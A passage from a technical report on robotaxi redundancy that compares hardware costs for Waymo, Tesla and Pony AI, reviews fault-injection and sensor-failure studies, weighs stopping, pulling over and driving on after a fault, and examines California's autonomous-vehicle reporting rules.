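| Tesla Cybercab, complete car | $25,000 | Morgan Stanley forecast |
| Waymo Jaguar, complete car | $200,000 | Morgan Stanley estimate |
| Waymo Ojai, complete car | $125,000 | Morgan Stanley estimate |
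| Waymo sixth-generation driving system | $85,000 | Morgan Stanley estimate |
| Waymo sixth-generation driving system | Under $20,000 | Press reports |

The two figures for Waymo's driving system can't both describe the same thing. Electrek's *Waymo shuts down ‘can’t scale’ argument* (2025) gave the lower one as an expected cost, without a source. Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* repeated it in February 2026, citing only the earlier article. That month, newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) attributed the figure to Waymo, but neither of Waymo's two posts introducing the system contains a price.

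The $20,000 figure for the driving system is also hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's $125,000 estimate for the complete car. The Ojai's base vehicle reportedly costs about $38,000, so the total would be about $58,000, less than half that estimate. The $20,000 might cover only the sensors, or be a future price at high volume, but neither explanation appears in the articles. The $85,000 estimate fits the other numbers better, though it comes from outside the company.

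Removing a $3,000 backup to save on the purchase price alone would make little difference to the cost of a ride. Pony AI bases its parts costs on a Chinese operating standard of 600,000 kilometers, or about 373,000 miles, according to ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025). If an Ojai lasted that long, its $125,000 purchase price would come to about 34 cents a mile, and the backup would add less than one cent a mile before upkeep. By comparison, Morgan Stanley puts Waymo's cost at $1.43 a mile, falling to $0.99 by 2028, according to Sherwood News.

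### How Waymo removed 17 sensors

Sixteen of the 17 sensors Waymo removed were cameras. The new system has 13 cameras. If each has 17 megapixels, together they capture 221 megapixels at a time, about as many as 28 eight-megapixel cameras.

In its February 2026 post, Waymo wrote that the new camera costs the same as a traditional automotive camera but has much higher resolution. Waymo also moved more processing into its custom chips, which replaced several other components. Lidar and radar chips had become cheaper across the industry as carmakers put more of them in consumer cars. Waymo can also vary the equipment by climate, for example by adding extra sensor cleaning only to cars in cold cities.

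Waymo has published few cost figures. Waymo (2020) wrote that its fifth-generation sensors cost half as much as the previous set, but gave no price for either. Waymo claimed a "significantly reduced cost" for the sixth generation in 2024 and a "lower cost" in 2026, but gave no percentage or dollar figure.

Morgan Stanley's estimates suggest that removing sensors produced only part of the saving. An Ojai costs about $75,000 less than a Jaguar, with about $37,000 of the saving coming from the base vehicle and roughly $40,000 from the driving system, through cheaper lidars and chips as well as fewer cameras. Waymo spokesperson Chris Bonelli called the reduction in sensors "one big part" of making the car cheaper to scale and said it also simplified manufacturing, according to Molla.

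Pony AI reported a 70 percent cut in the cost of its driving system while keeping more sensors. Its seventh-generation car has 27, according to TechNode: 14 cameras, nine lidars and four radars. The company's chief executive, James Peng, said its cars cost 20 to 30 percent less than Waymo's, but he gave no exact figures. If a car with nine lidars can cost less than one with four, the price and production volume of each part probably matter more than the number of sensors.

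### The cost case for cameras only

In 2019 Elon Musk called lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary", according to Fortune. The claim that they are expensive is now much weaker. Nine lidars at Hesai's average price would cost about $1,800, and Pony AI's target cost for a complete car is slightly below Morgan Stanley's estimate for a Tesla robotaxi.

Tesla seems to have a large cost advantage over Waymo. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Tesla robotaxi costs $89,000 less than Waymo's Ojai, and that Waymo's cost per mile is nearly double Tesla's. Sensors can't explain all of that difference, because the estimate for Waymo also includes a separate base vehicle, its computers and the work of fitting the system in small volumes. Tesla also avoids the cost of cleaning, calibrating and testing other types of sensor, which could be a better economic argument for cameras than the price of lidar.

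Lidar is unnecessary only if robotaxis are safe enough without it. Ashok Elluswamy told investors that Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents", and argued that this validated a camera-only design. DSHR's Blog (2026) points out that Tesla decides which incidents are notable. Even if there were no incidents of any kind over that distance, the true rate could be as high as one per 127,000 miles, at 95 percent confidence. Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Tesla's total is also little evidence about backups unless some of the cars lost a camera while driving, which Elluswamy's reported claim doesn't address.

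### When an extra part makes a car less safe

A backup needs a mechanism to switch it on, and that mechanism can fail too. Suppose the switch fails once in a million hours, disabling both a part and its spare. Adding the switch and a spare would still make a computer that fails once in 10,000 hours much more reliable, because the switch fails 100 times less often than the computer. But adding them to a mechanical part that breaks once in 100 million hours would make failure about 100 times more frequent.

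Extra parts also need more connections. One computer that controls one steering system and one braking system needs two command links, while two computers that can each control two steering systems and two braking systems need eight. Each added link can fail because of a loose connector, a delayed message or mismatched software versions.

False alarms grow with the number of monitors. If each monitor wrongly reports a fault once in 100,000 hours, a car with 50 monitors will have a false alarm every 2,000 hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving 12 hours a day would have 24 false alarms a day, and each could stop a healthy car in traffic. In 2021 a false alarm shut down the driving system of a Pony AI test car in California, and the car crashed. Engineers can make the monitors less sensitive, but the monitors will then miss more real faults.

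These problems strengthen the case for removing parts that add little, but they don't identify which parts those are.

### Removing, moving or merging parts

In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (November 2026), Ferreira and Fallahi propose a method for finding parts that can be removed. They treat safety as a pass-or-fail requirement and compare costs only among the designs that pass, so no saving can make up for a car that detects too little of its surroundings after a camera fails.

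They demonstrated the method on an imaginary car with 18 parts: eight sensors, two computers, two network paths, two power supplies and four steering and braking units. They invented the inputs, including how well each sensor works in fog and how much it costs. The results illustrate the method, but Waymo and Zoox can't use them to decide which parts to remove.

The researchers scored the car on 16 abilities, such as detecting objects and estimating distance, in six settings that included night, rain and fog. They repeated this for 11 kinds of fault. Where several sensors contribute to an ability, their combined score is

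*s* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)…

Two sensors that score 0.75 each therefore score about 0.94 together, so the second adds much less than the first. Ferreira and Fallahi chose this formula to represent diminishing returns. The combined score isn't a probability, and it doesn't account for a single cause that disables both sensors. For each of the other types of part, only the best one still working counts. The weakest layer limits the car's overall score for each ability, so excellent sensors can't compensate for a failed steering system.

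A second check applies to each direction separately. A car might have plenty of working sensors overall but too few that cover the road ahead. To pass, it has to keep at least these shares of the original design's performance:

| Type of ability | Normal driving | Must keep driving after a fault | Only has to stop after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| Finding its location | 90% | 80% | 60% |
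| Planning | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Control | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Safety and fallback | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A car that only has to stop needs fewer abilities, so in the study the same fault can require different hardware depending on what the car has to do next.

The original car failed the gate when it had to keep driving after every kind of sensor fault. It fell short in six cases, and did worst at judging the speed of traffic ahead in fog after its radars failed. Ferreira and Fallahi then tried all 32 combinations of driving on or stopping after each of five kinds of sensor problem. With its hardware unchanged, the original car passed under four of those policies, all of which let it stop after a camera, lidar or radar failure.

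The policy also affected how much each sensor mattered. Removing sensors one at a time created 292 additional failures of the directional check when the car had to keep driving after all five kinds of sensor problem, but 73 when it only had to stop. One company might therefore need a rear camera that another could remove from an otherwise identical car.

Even a backup system that only has to stop the car can need wide sensor coverage. *Pony.ai at Auto China 2026* argues that after a fault, a robotaxi should be able to keep driving and pull over instead of stopping in an active lane. A car that has to cross two lanes to reach the shoulder needs sensors covering the areas beside and behind it, while one that brakes in a straight line can manage with less coverage.

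Ferreira and Fallahi tested several ways of changing the hardware under each of the four policies that the original car had passed:

| Change | Cases tested | Cases that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one part | 72 | 2 |
| Remove two parts | 612 | 0 |
| Turn one sensor to face another way | 96 | 40 |
| Turn one sensor, then remove another part | 680 | 24 |
| Merge two sensors of the same type | 192 | 130 |

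The rear camera was the only part that could be removed without changing anything else, and only under two of the policies. Turning a sensor around sometimes allowed the car to do without another part, including 18 cases in which that part could not have been removed by itself.

Merging looked much more promising, but the result depends heavily on how much of one sensor's contribution another can take over. Ferreira and Fallahi assumed 50, 75 or 100 percent, and then deleted the redundant sensor. In the cheapest design, the front lidar takes over half of the rear lidar's contribution. On a real car, the body would probably block much of a front lidar's view to the rear, so engineers might need to move it to the roof or redesign it. Ferreira and Fallahi don't establish that either change is feasible, and they write that a developer would need evidence from real sensors to choose the percentage.

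The cost comparison includes hardware, integration, validation, maintenance and the work needed to make the change, with the original car's total set at 100. Merging the lidars lowered that total by only 5.55, even though it eliminated one of the more expensive sensors, because the remaining lidar needed upgrading and the new arrangement needed testing.

They then varied 12 of the cost assumptions, typically from about half to as much as twice their original values, and sampled 5,000 combinations. The merged design was cheaper in all of them. The median saving was 4.78 and the smallest was 0.75. The result is robust within the ranges they chose, but those ranges didn't come from production data. The price of lidar had the strongest influence. As lidars get cheaper, a developer saves less by removing one, which weakens the economic case for this design.

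The model also leaves out the cost of stopping more often, including towing, interrupted trips and idle cars. The cheapest design passed only after the researchers changed its response to four kinds of sensor problem from driving on to stopping. If the original car costs $100,000 over its life, the merger saves $5,550. If each additional stop costs $300 in retrieval and lost fares, nineteen stops, or about four a year over five years, would wipe out that saving.

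A developer might reasonably choose a different design. Merging the radars saved less than merging the lidars, but it left a larger safety margin and required fewer changes to the stopping policy. The researchers ended with 15 combinations of design and policy, each with some advantage over the others, and didn't choose one as the best overall.

### Software estimates in place of spare hardware

Another way to remove a spare sensor is to calculate what it would have measured. Bosch, a major supplier of car parts, promotes this idea in *Virtual Redundancy*, a July 2026 white paper. Its proposed AI models would estimate a car's motion and other quantities from data the car already collects, such as wheel speeds and camera images.

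Bosch proposes checking the AI with a separate monitor, which would assess whether the situation resembles those used to validate the model and how uncertain the model's estimate is. If the monitor found a problem, the car would switch to a simpler physics-based estimate, or to a reduced driving mode, and move toward a safe stop.

Turn rate is a good example of a quantity that software can estimate. If the right and left wheels move at speeds *v*ᵣ and *v*ₗ and are a distance *w* apart, the car turns at a rate of approximately

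*ω* = (*v*ᵣ − *v*ₗ)/*w*

If the right wheel is moving at 10.16 meters per second, the left at 9.84, and they are 1.6 meters apart, the car is turning at 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. A car that has lost its gyroscope could use this estimate to hold its lane. But on ice, where accuracy matters most, a right wheel that slips and spins 5 percent too fast would wrongly raise the estimate to about 30 degrees per second.

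A software estimate also shares the weaknesses of its inputs. If a model uses camera images to replace a radar, the car loses both the image and the estimate when mud covers the camera. Software can't recover information that the remaining sensors never recorded. For example, it can't determine the color of a traffic light from lidar distances. It may produce a convincing guess, which could be worse than reporting that the measurement is missing.

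Bosch claims its approach can reduce safety hardware overhead by up to 30% and integration time by up to 40%. It provides no test results and doesn't explain how it calculated either figure. The 30% applies only to safety hardware, so the largest saving on a car with $10,000 worth of it would be $3,000. Bosch also acknowledges that replacing hardware with software requires more monitoring and validation, so some of the saving would go toward more testing.

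Academic research offers limited support for removing sensors. Ferreira and Fallahi describe a 2022 study by Viana and colleagues in which a vehicle used other sensors to keep estimating its location after a failure, with reduced performance. They also describe LiGenCam, which reconstructs camera images from lidar data under restricted conditions. They conclude that such methods could help a car reassign work after a fault, but they don't establish that a developer can remove the original sensor from a production robotaxi.

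For now, software estimates seem best suited to quantities that several working sensors can determine, such as speed and turn rate, and to the short time a car needs to reach a safe stop. A developer that wanted its cars to finish trips on estimated data would need much stronger evidence, including tests on slippery roads and tests with several inputs impaired at once.

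## Experiments that make parts fail on purpose

Engineers can test a backup by deliberately making the part it backs up fail, a method called fault injection. They might flip a bit in a computer's memory, delay a message by half a second, turn a camera's picture black, or freeze the brake command at its last value. They then check whether the car holds its lane and keeps its distance from other traffic, and whether it finishes the trip or stops. If it stops, they also check whether it did so safely.

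A good experiment also repeats the same drive without the fault. If a car with a failed camera passes a parked truck with 40 centimeters to spare, the failure may be the cause, or the car may always pass trucks that closely.

The choice of score matters too. *CARLA*, a widely used driving simulator, ranks cars by a driving score. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), which tests cars with a degraded camera, lidar or both, uses this score:

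driving score = share of the route completed × infraction multiplier

The score is the fraction of the route completed times a multiplier that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. A car that loses its lidar halfway through the route and pulls over without an infraction scores 0.5, the same as a car that finishes the route but commits enough infractions to halve its multiplier. The score is therefore a poor way to judge a backup designed to stop the car.

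### Simulation, bench and test track

In simulation, researchers can crash a car thousands of times and inject a fault at the same moment in each run. But they often run the driving software on a powerful workstation, which can hide delays that would occur on the car's own computer. A bench test, also called a hardware-in-the-loop test, runs the software on the kind of computer a car might carry, while a simulator supplies the sensor data and carries out the commands. A track test adds real tires, brakes and weather, but it is slow, and some faults are too dangerous to try there.

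In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) put the cost of their test bench's hardware at under $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test car. Each run takes about 12 minutes, so 1,000 runs take 200 hours. They estimate that preparing 20 types of fault by hand would add 240 hours. They trained a language model to write the test scenarios instead, which cuts preparation to just over three hours.

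The test bench ran a research driving system that received ten pictures a second from each camera. The table shows the percentage of drives that succeeded in tests engineers had prepared by hand, when the system lost some of those pictures.

| Maneuver | 1% of pictures lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Taking a sharp curve | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
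| Overtaking | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |

The same fault was a minor problem for a car following traffic and a serious one for a car overtaking. A sensible fail-degraded response might therefore be to continue the trip without overtaking. However, the success rates don't separate crashes from safely abandoned maneuvers, so they can't show how dangerous the failures were.

The three maneuvers ranked in the same order in the scenarios written by the language model, but their success rates differed. With 10 percent of pictures lost, overtaking succeeded 62 percent of the time instead of 55. Automated tests like these look more useful for finding weak points than for estimating failure rates.

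The bench uses a real computer but simulates the steering, brakes and power supply. None of the experiments in this section cut the power to a real steering motor or jammed a real brake pump, so they provide little evidence about the mechanical backups that Waymo and Zoox describe.

### When a camera or lidar disappears

Most tests of sensor loss use recorded drives. Researchers delete one sensor's data and count how many objects the perception software still finds. A common source is nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars with six cameras, five radars and one lidar.

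The usual score is mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 100. It rises when the software finds more of the real objects in roughly the right place, and falls when it reports objects that aren't there. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, used it to compare their own detector, MoME, with earlier ones on nuScenes:

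| Detector | Sensors it was built for | All working | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.9 | – | – |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 56.2 | – | – |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| CMT | Both | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME | Both | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detected almost nothing, even though all six cameras still delivered clear images. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 34.9 with the same six, so the images contained useful information that BEVFusion couldn't use without lidar.

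This can happen because lidar supplied accurate distances throughout training, so the network could perform well without learning to estimate them from pictures. The network also learned to process camera and lidar data mixed together, so when the lidar half goes blank, the mixture is unlike anything in its training data, and the error spreads through the later steps. Some designs depend on lidar even more directly. *CrossRay3D* (2025) points out that TransFusion, another detector, fails without lidar because of its two-stage design.

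Developers can reduce this dependence by hiding sensors during training, as CMT's developers did. Park and colleagues trained MoME with the lidar hidden in a third of the examples, the cameras hidden in another third, and nothing hidden in the rest. MoME has three decoders, which turn sensor data into a list of objects. One uses lidar, one uses cameras and one uses both. A router learned from the examples with missing sensors to choose a decoder separately for each possible object. When the lidar was missing, the router sent 92 percent of possible objects to the camera decoder. When the cameras were missing, it sent all of them to the lidar decoder. This form of failover inside the neural network added only 4 milliseconds to a processing time of 270 milliseconds.

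Choosing object by object also helped MoME with partial failures, which it was not trained on. When the lidar covered only the 120 degrees in front of the car, BEVFusion's score fell to 22.0 and MoME's to 50.6.

The two detectors trained with missing sensors also scored at least as well as BEVFusion when every sensor worked, so the training did not obviously hurt normal performance. But the detectors differ in other ways, so the training may not fully explain their results. MoME still lost 40 percent of its score without lidar, because training cannot make a camera measure distance as precisely as a laser.

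Small drops in a detector's score can understate the effect of losing cameras. *CrossRay3D*'s detector scored 70.0 with every sensor, 68.5 without the front camera and 66.5 without any cameras. These scores average over objects in every direction, so they can fall only slightly even when detection straight ahead gets much worse. The test's ten object types also don't include traffic lights, which only a camera can read.

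Sensors can also cut out for a moment and return. Li, Ma and Li (2026) randomly removed camera and lidar data from the nuScenes dataset, independently of each other. When each was missing 30 percent of the time, both were missing about 9 percent of the time, and the CMT detector's score fell from 70.1 to 42.9. Their add-on, *ModalPatch*, predicts the missing data from the six previous frames and works without retraining the detector. It raised the score to 58.8.

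Such a memory can help a robotaxi keep track of a parked van or a car moving steadily, but it can't reveal a child who steps into the road while both sensors are out. Prediction can therefore help the robotaxi through a brief glitch or the first moments of a stop, but would be a weak basis for finishing a trip.

These results all come from nuScenes, a small dataset whose 150 validation scenes last 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes in total. The scenes are recordings that can't respond to the software, so they don't show whether a missed object would have caused a crash. A nuScenes car has only one lidar, which a single fault can disable, while a Waymo with four lidars would lose them all only through several faults or a common cause. The experiments are good evidence that a fused network can fail badly when it loses a sensor, and that its training affects how badly, but they don't measure how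 a commercial robotaxi would perform.

### Corrupted memory and wrong commands

Computing faults are harder to test than sensor loss because there are so many possible faults. A particle from space can flip any one of billions of bits at any moment in a drive. Most flips have no noticeable effect, so researchers can spend weeks injecting faults without learning much.

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They injected 2,400 random faults into the graphics processor that ran DriveAV in simulation. About 7.4 percent of the faults crashed or froze the software, and 1.9 percent silently changed the commands to the car. None of the faults created a hazard, which the researchers defined as coming within a meter of an obstacle ahead or leaving the lane.

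The silent errors were harmless partly because the system calculated new commands many times a second, so a correct one soon replaced a bad one. Other software smoothed out sudden changes, and the car usually had enough space to recover.

The crashes and freezes would require a backup computer to take over. Jha and colleagues expected that backups could handle them but didn't test a takeover, so their results aren't evidence that failover works. The results do suggest that visible computer failures are several times as common as silent wrong commands, at least for this kind of fault.

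To find dangerous faults faster, they built a tool called DriveFI. It tracks the car's margin of safety,

*δ* = *d*ₛₐ𝒻ₑ − *d*ₛₜₒₚ

where *d*ₛₐ𝒻ₑ is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*ₛₜₒₚ is how far it needs to stop. DriveFI uses a probabilistic model of the driving system to predict which faults would turn a positive margin negative. In one example, another car changed lanes in front of the simulated car and cut its margin from 20 meters to 2. DriveFI then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed.

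Each Apollo driving scenario allowed 98,400 combinations of fault and timing, which would have taken 615 days to simulate. DriveFI identified 561 critical faults across three scenarios in less than four hours. When the researchers simulated these faults, 460 (82 percent) caused a hazard, whereas 5,000 random injections over several weeks had caused none.

The 82 percent measures how well DriveFI finds faults that cause hazards, not how often computer faults cause them. The random result is closer to a natural failure rate, but finding no hazards in 5,000 trials doesn't prove that random faults are harmless. The true share that cause hazards could still be as high as 0.06 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If each car in a fleet of 20,000 had one such fault a month, there could be up to 144 hazards a year.

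Newer work has found the same contrast inside neural networks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that requires a human to watch the road. They flipped two bits among the millions of stored numbers that determine how its network behaves. They then let the altered network drive in simulation, with 400 runs for each method of injecting the fault:

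| Bits flipped | Moment of the fault | Got too close to the car ahead | Left the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% |
| Chosen to do harm | Random | 31% | 68% |
| Chosen to do harm | When the car was most vulnerable | 42% | 76% |

Choosing which bits to flip mattered far more than choosing when to flip them. The most harmful flips usually changed a number's sign or exponent, which can turn a small value into a huge or negative one. On a newer version of OpenPilot, chosen flips still made the car get too close in 35 percent of runs and leave its lane in 50 percent.

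Failover might prevent many of these hazards. Standard error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit and detect, but not repair, two. On average, the hazards in the last row appeared 3.6 seconds after the fault, and those from flips that steered the car right appeared after 1.3 seconds. A computer that shut itself down as soon as its memory reported an error could hand over in time if the backup needed only a few tenths of a second. Zhao and colleagues instead left the corrupted network in control, so their results show what can happen when the car doesn't detect a fault or doesn't respond to it. For these faults, good diagnostic coverage would matter more than a third computer.

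The harm a fault does also depends on where it occurs. On Yuan and Kurdahi's bench, bit flips did the most harm in the control software, less in planning, and the least in perception. Among DriveFI's critical faults, the most common targets were also late in the processing chain, with 24 percent changing the throttle command and 18 percent changing the input to the controller that smooths commands. A bad steering command moves the car at once, while an error in one image may disappear when the next arrives. Developers could therefore gain a lot from a simple, separate check on the final commands.

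### Monitoring perception and switching to something simpler

A car can also switch to a backup when its perception seems wrong, even if no part has broken. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design with two monitors for this purpose.

The function monitor compares the objects reported by several neural networks, but only within a safety zone that grows with the car's speed and follows its steering. If one network disagrees with the majority by more than a set tolerance, the system excludes it. The anomaly monitor looks for scenes unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the car is supposed to stop relying on neural networks and switch to a simpler method, which groups neighboring lidar points and uses fixed rules to classify each group by shape. For example, a rectangle is probably a vehicle, and a cylinder is probably a pedestrian.

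The team tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot in Germany. In one test, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network reported a truck, while the lidar network recorded some points but didn't identify a vehicle. The function monitor detected the conflict, which it couldn't settle by majority vote with only two networks, and triggered an emergency stop.

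In the other scene, a person lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and again triggered an emergency stop. The researchers then retrained the perception network on the recorded data. The retrained network recognized a pedestrian on the second encounter, so the monitor raised no alarm.

Aslam and colleagues describe their evaluation as qualitative and don't report how often the monitors miss a problem or raise a false alarm, or how quickly they react. They also write that the automatic switch to the simpler method was "not yet validated". The tests show that a monitor can trigger a stop, but not that the car can switch to another perception method and keep driving.

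The proposed backup also has weak points that a future test should cover. It needs lidar, so it wouldn't help if the lidar failed. Its fixed rules look for pedestrians shaped like upright cylinders, so they might not recognize a person lying down, even if that person caused the switch to the backup.

It might not need to recognize the pedestrian, though. The car in the first scene had good reason to stop whether the object was a truck or a box. The safety layer in *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses lidar clustering only to detect that an obstacle exists, and leaves identifying it to the main driving software. Because the method is simple, engineers can work out in advance the conditions in which it is guaranteed to detect an obstacle. The paper reports that, in simulations with Baidu's Apollo, the safety layer could protect the car when Apollo missed an obstacle,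 as long as those conditions held.

### Stopping, pulling over or driving on

None of these experiments compares all three main responses to the same detected fault, so the arguments for each rely mostly on braking distances and on what the car can still do.

Zheng and colleagues provide a useful way to frame the choice. They divide responses to known faults into those that preserve the car's task and those that end it. For either to work, the car must be in a state *x* from which it can remain safe with its reduced abilities. They write this condition as

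for every *x* in *X*, there is a command *u* such that *f*(*x*, *u*) is also in *X*

Here *f* describes how the damaged car moves, and *X* is a set of safe states. In other words, the car must always have at least one command that keeps it safe, and must still have one after carrying it out.

A fault can make a car's speed unsafe even if nothing else changes. Suppose a car has 100 meters of clear road ahead and needs one second to react. If its brakes can slow it at 6 meters per second squared, it can stop in time from 65 miles per hour. If those brakes fail and the backup manages only 3 meters per second squared, it can stop in time only from about 48. If the fault happens at 65, no response can fully make up for the car's speed. A cautious design would always leave enough space to stop with the backup brakes.

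**Stopping in the lane** demands the least of the car, so it may be the only option after a severe failure. Braking gently makes it much safer. A driver following at 65 miles per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared would need a gap of about 44 meters to avoid hitting a robotaxi that also brakes at 6, but only about 7 meters if the robotaxi brakes at 3. But the gentle stop takes twice as long, and the car has to keep steering throughout.

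The car is still a hazard after it stops. A driver approaching at 65 miles per hour, with the same reaction time and brakes, needs about 114 meters to stop. If the robotaxi is just past a blind curve or the top of a hill, the driver may not see it from that far away.

**Pulling over** gets the car out of this danger, but the car needs to see beside and behind itself, steer reliably and find an empty space. If it can't see the next lane, changing lanes may be more dangerous than stopping where it is. Pulling over may take only a few seconds on a quiet street with parking spaces, but on a freeway the car may have to cross several lanes, and a narrow shoulder may leave part of it in traffic.

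Driving on slowly makes sense when the car has a well-understood fault and nowhere good to stop, such as in a tunnel or on a bridge without a shoulder. A slow car is also easier to avoid than a stopped one. A driver going 65 miles per hour who notices the car from 100 meters away has about 7.5 seconds before reaching it if it is moving at 35 miles per hour, but only 3.4 seconds if it is stopped. However, the car remains exposed to faster traffic and to a second failure for longer, so ten minutes at 35 miles per hour on a freeway could easily be worse than one minute on the shoulder.

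| Response | What must still work | When it is the safer choice | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and enough steering to hold the lane | Low speeds and good visibility, or when the car can't trust its sensors or commands | Fast traffic, blind curves, tunnels, rail crossings |
| Pull over | Brakes, steering, and sensing ahead, beside and behind | A clear space nearby and enough time to reach it | Side or rear sensors are lost, or the shoulder is narrow or occupied |
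| Drive on slowly | All essential functions, with sensor range to match the speed | A known, limited fault and a better stopping place close by | The cause is unclear, no backup remains, or traffic is much faster |

The best response to a failure can change within a few seconds. A car that loses one camera in a tunnel might drive slowly to the exit and then pull over. But if its computer started sending commands late on the way, it would be better to stop immediately.

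Brettin and colleagues suggest planning for this before the trip, by operating a remotely assisted vehicle only where a dedicated onboard system could still carry out a minimal risk maneuver. They are mainly concerned with a lost connection, for example while a remote operator guides a car through a construction site that its own software can't handle. The car might then hit a worker or another vehicle.

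The same rule would be useful for other faults. A robotaxi whose backup can only brake in its lane might be acceptable on streets with a 25 mph limit, but it would need a much better backup on a freeway. To support that decision, the developer could inject the same fault on each type of road and publish the outcomes. The public descriptions from Waymo and Zoox don't include such results.

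## What crash reports, recalls and state records show about whole fleets

Companies must tell regulators about some of what goes wrong on public roads. The resulting records cover far more driving than any experiment. But regulators set them up to find dangerous cars and blocked streets, so the records rarely include faults that a car handled well.

If one of a robotaxi's two computers fails and the other takes over so the car can finish its trip, the company would normally not have to report the failure under the rules in the table. If the same fault left the car stuck in a lane in California, the company would have to report the stop, but it might not have to say that a computer caused it.

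| Record | What a company reports | Does failed hardware appear? | Does a successful failover appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagements (ended in 2026) | A test car's driving system switching off after a failure or for safety | Yes, if automated driving ended | No |
| California system failures | A test driver or other human user taking over after a malfunction | Yes, with a cause code | No |
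| California immobilizations | A driverless car stuck in an active lane until a person retrieves or drives it | The stop does, but the cause may not | No |
| California hard braking | A test car braking sharply on a faster road | Only if it leads to hard braking | Only if the switch causes hard braking |
| Federal crash reports | A crash with the driving system on | Only if a crash follows | Only if the car crashes anyway |
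| Federal recalls | A safety defect in a group of cars | Only if it amounts to such a defect | No |

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, companies that tested automated cars in California had to report their disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the car detected a failure in its technology or because safety required the test driver to take over.

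The last set covers the year to November 30, 2025. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles that year, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Nearly half of those miles, 4.19 million, were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

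The DMV's announcement doesn't give the number of disengagements or divide them by cause. Companies described the circumstances of each one in their reports, so finding the share due to hardware would require sorting those descriptions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) does this for earlier reports and proposes an initial set of categories for the causes.

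Even the exact share of disengagements caused by hardware would be a poor measure of how well backups work. A test driver may take over from a failing computer before the backup can act. If the backup takes over and keeps driving, the autonomous mode stays on, so no disengagement occurs. A company could therefore report fewer hardware disengagements because fewer parts failed or because more failovers worked.

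The reports also left out paid driverless service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to September 2025, according to the California State Assembly, and any of those miles driven under its deployment permit were exempt. Cars in driverless service depend most on their backups because nobody in them is ready to drive.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains why the agency dropped the reports. The DMV says that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, and that the results "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The text of the old rule was narrower than that, but a driver who takes over as a precaution can usually argue that safety required it.

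The DMV had good reason to be dissatisfied with disengagement reports. If one company tells its test drivers to take over early near schools and another tells them to wait, the more cautious company will report more disengagements. The DMV warned that the figures weren't designed for comparing companies. Stakeholders had also asked for a narrower measure, partly to reduce the burden of reporting. The state replaced the old reports with several new ones instead of keeping them and adding a cause code.

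### System failures without a person to take over

The new rules took effect on April 28, 2026. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies that test cars began filing monthly reports on August 26, and those with cars in regular service had to file their first quarterly reports by September 30, the last day of the first quarter covered. The next quarterly reports are due on December 31. The first figures don't appear to be public yet, and the DMV's instructions to companies don't include a publication date.

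One of the new reports has the detail that a study of backups would need. It covers system failures, which are malfunctions that keep the driving system from driving reliably. In the California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, a company gives each failure one or more cause codes, including 1 for software, 2 for hardware and 7 for loss of communication, and must also describe the cause in plain language.

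But the report doesn't cover driverless cars. The testing rule is confusing on this point. It requires companies to report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, then adds that they must report all system failures, whatever their simulations predict would have happened next. The California DMV clarifies in its statement of reasons that the requirement applies only when a test driver takes over or performs the fallback.

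The rule for cars in regular service has the same gap. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, a company reports a system failure when a "fallback ready user" takes over. Robotaxis, unlike Level 3 cars, have no such person, so if a robotaxi's main computer fails and the backup steers it to the curb, the company has no system failure to report.

The rule could also produce misleading zeros. Every company with a deployment permit has to file this report, even if only to report no system failures, so a robotaxi company might report none in a quarter when dozens of its computers had failed.

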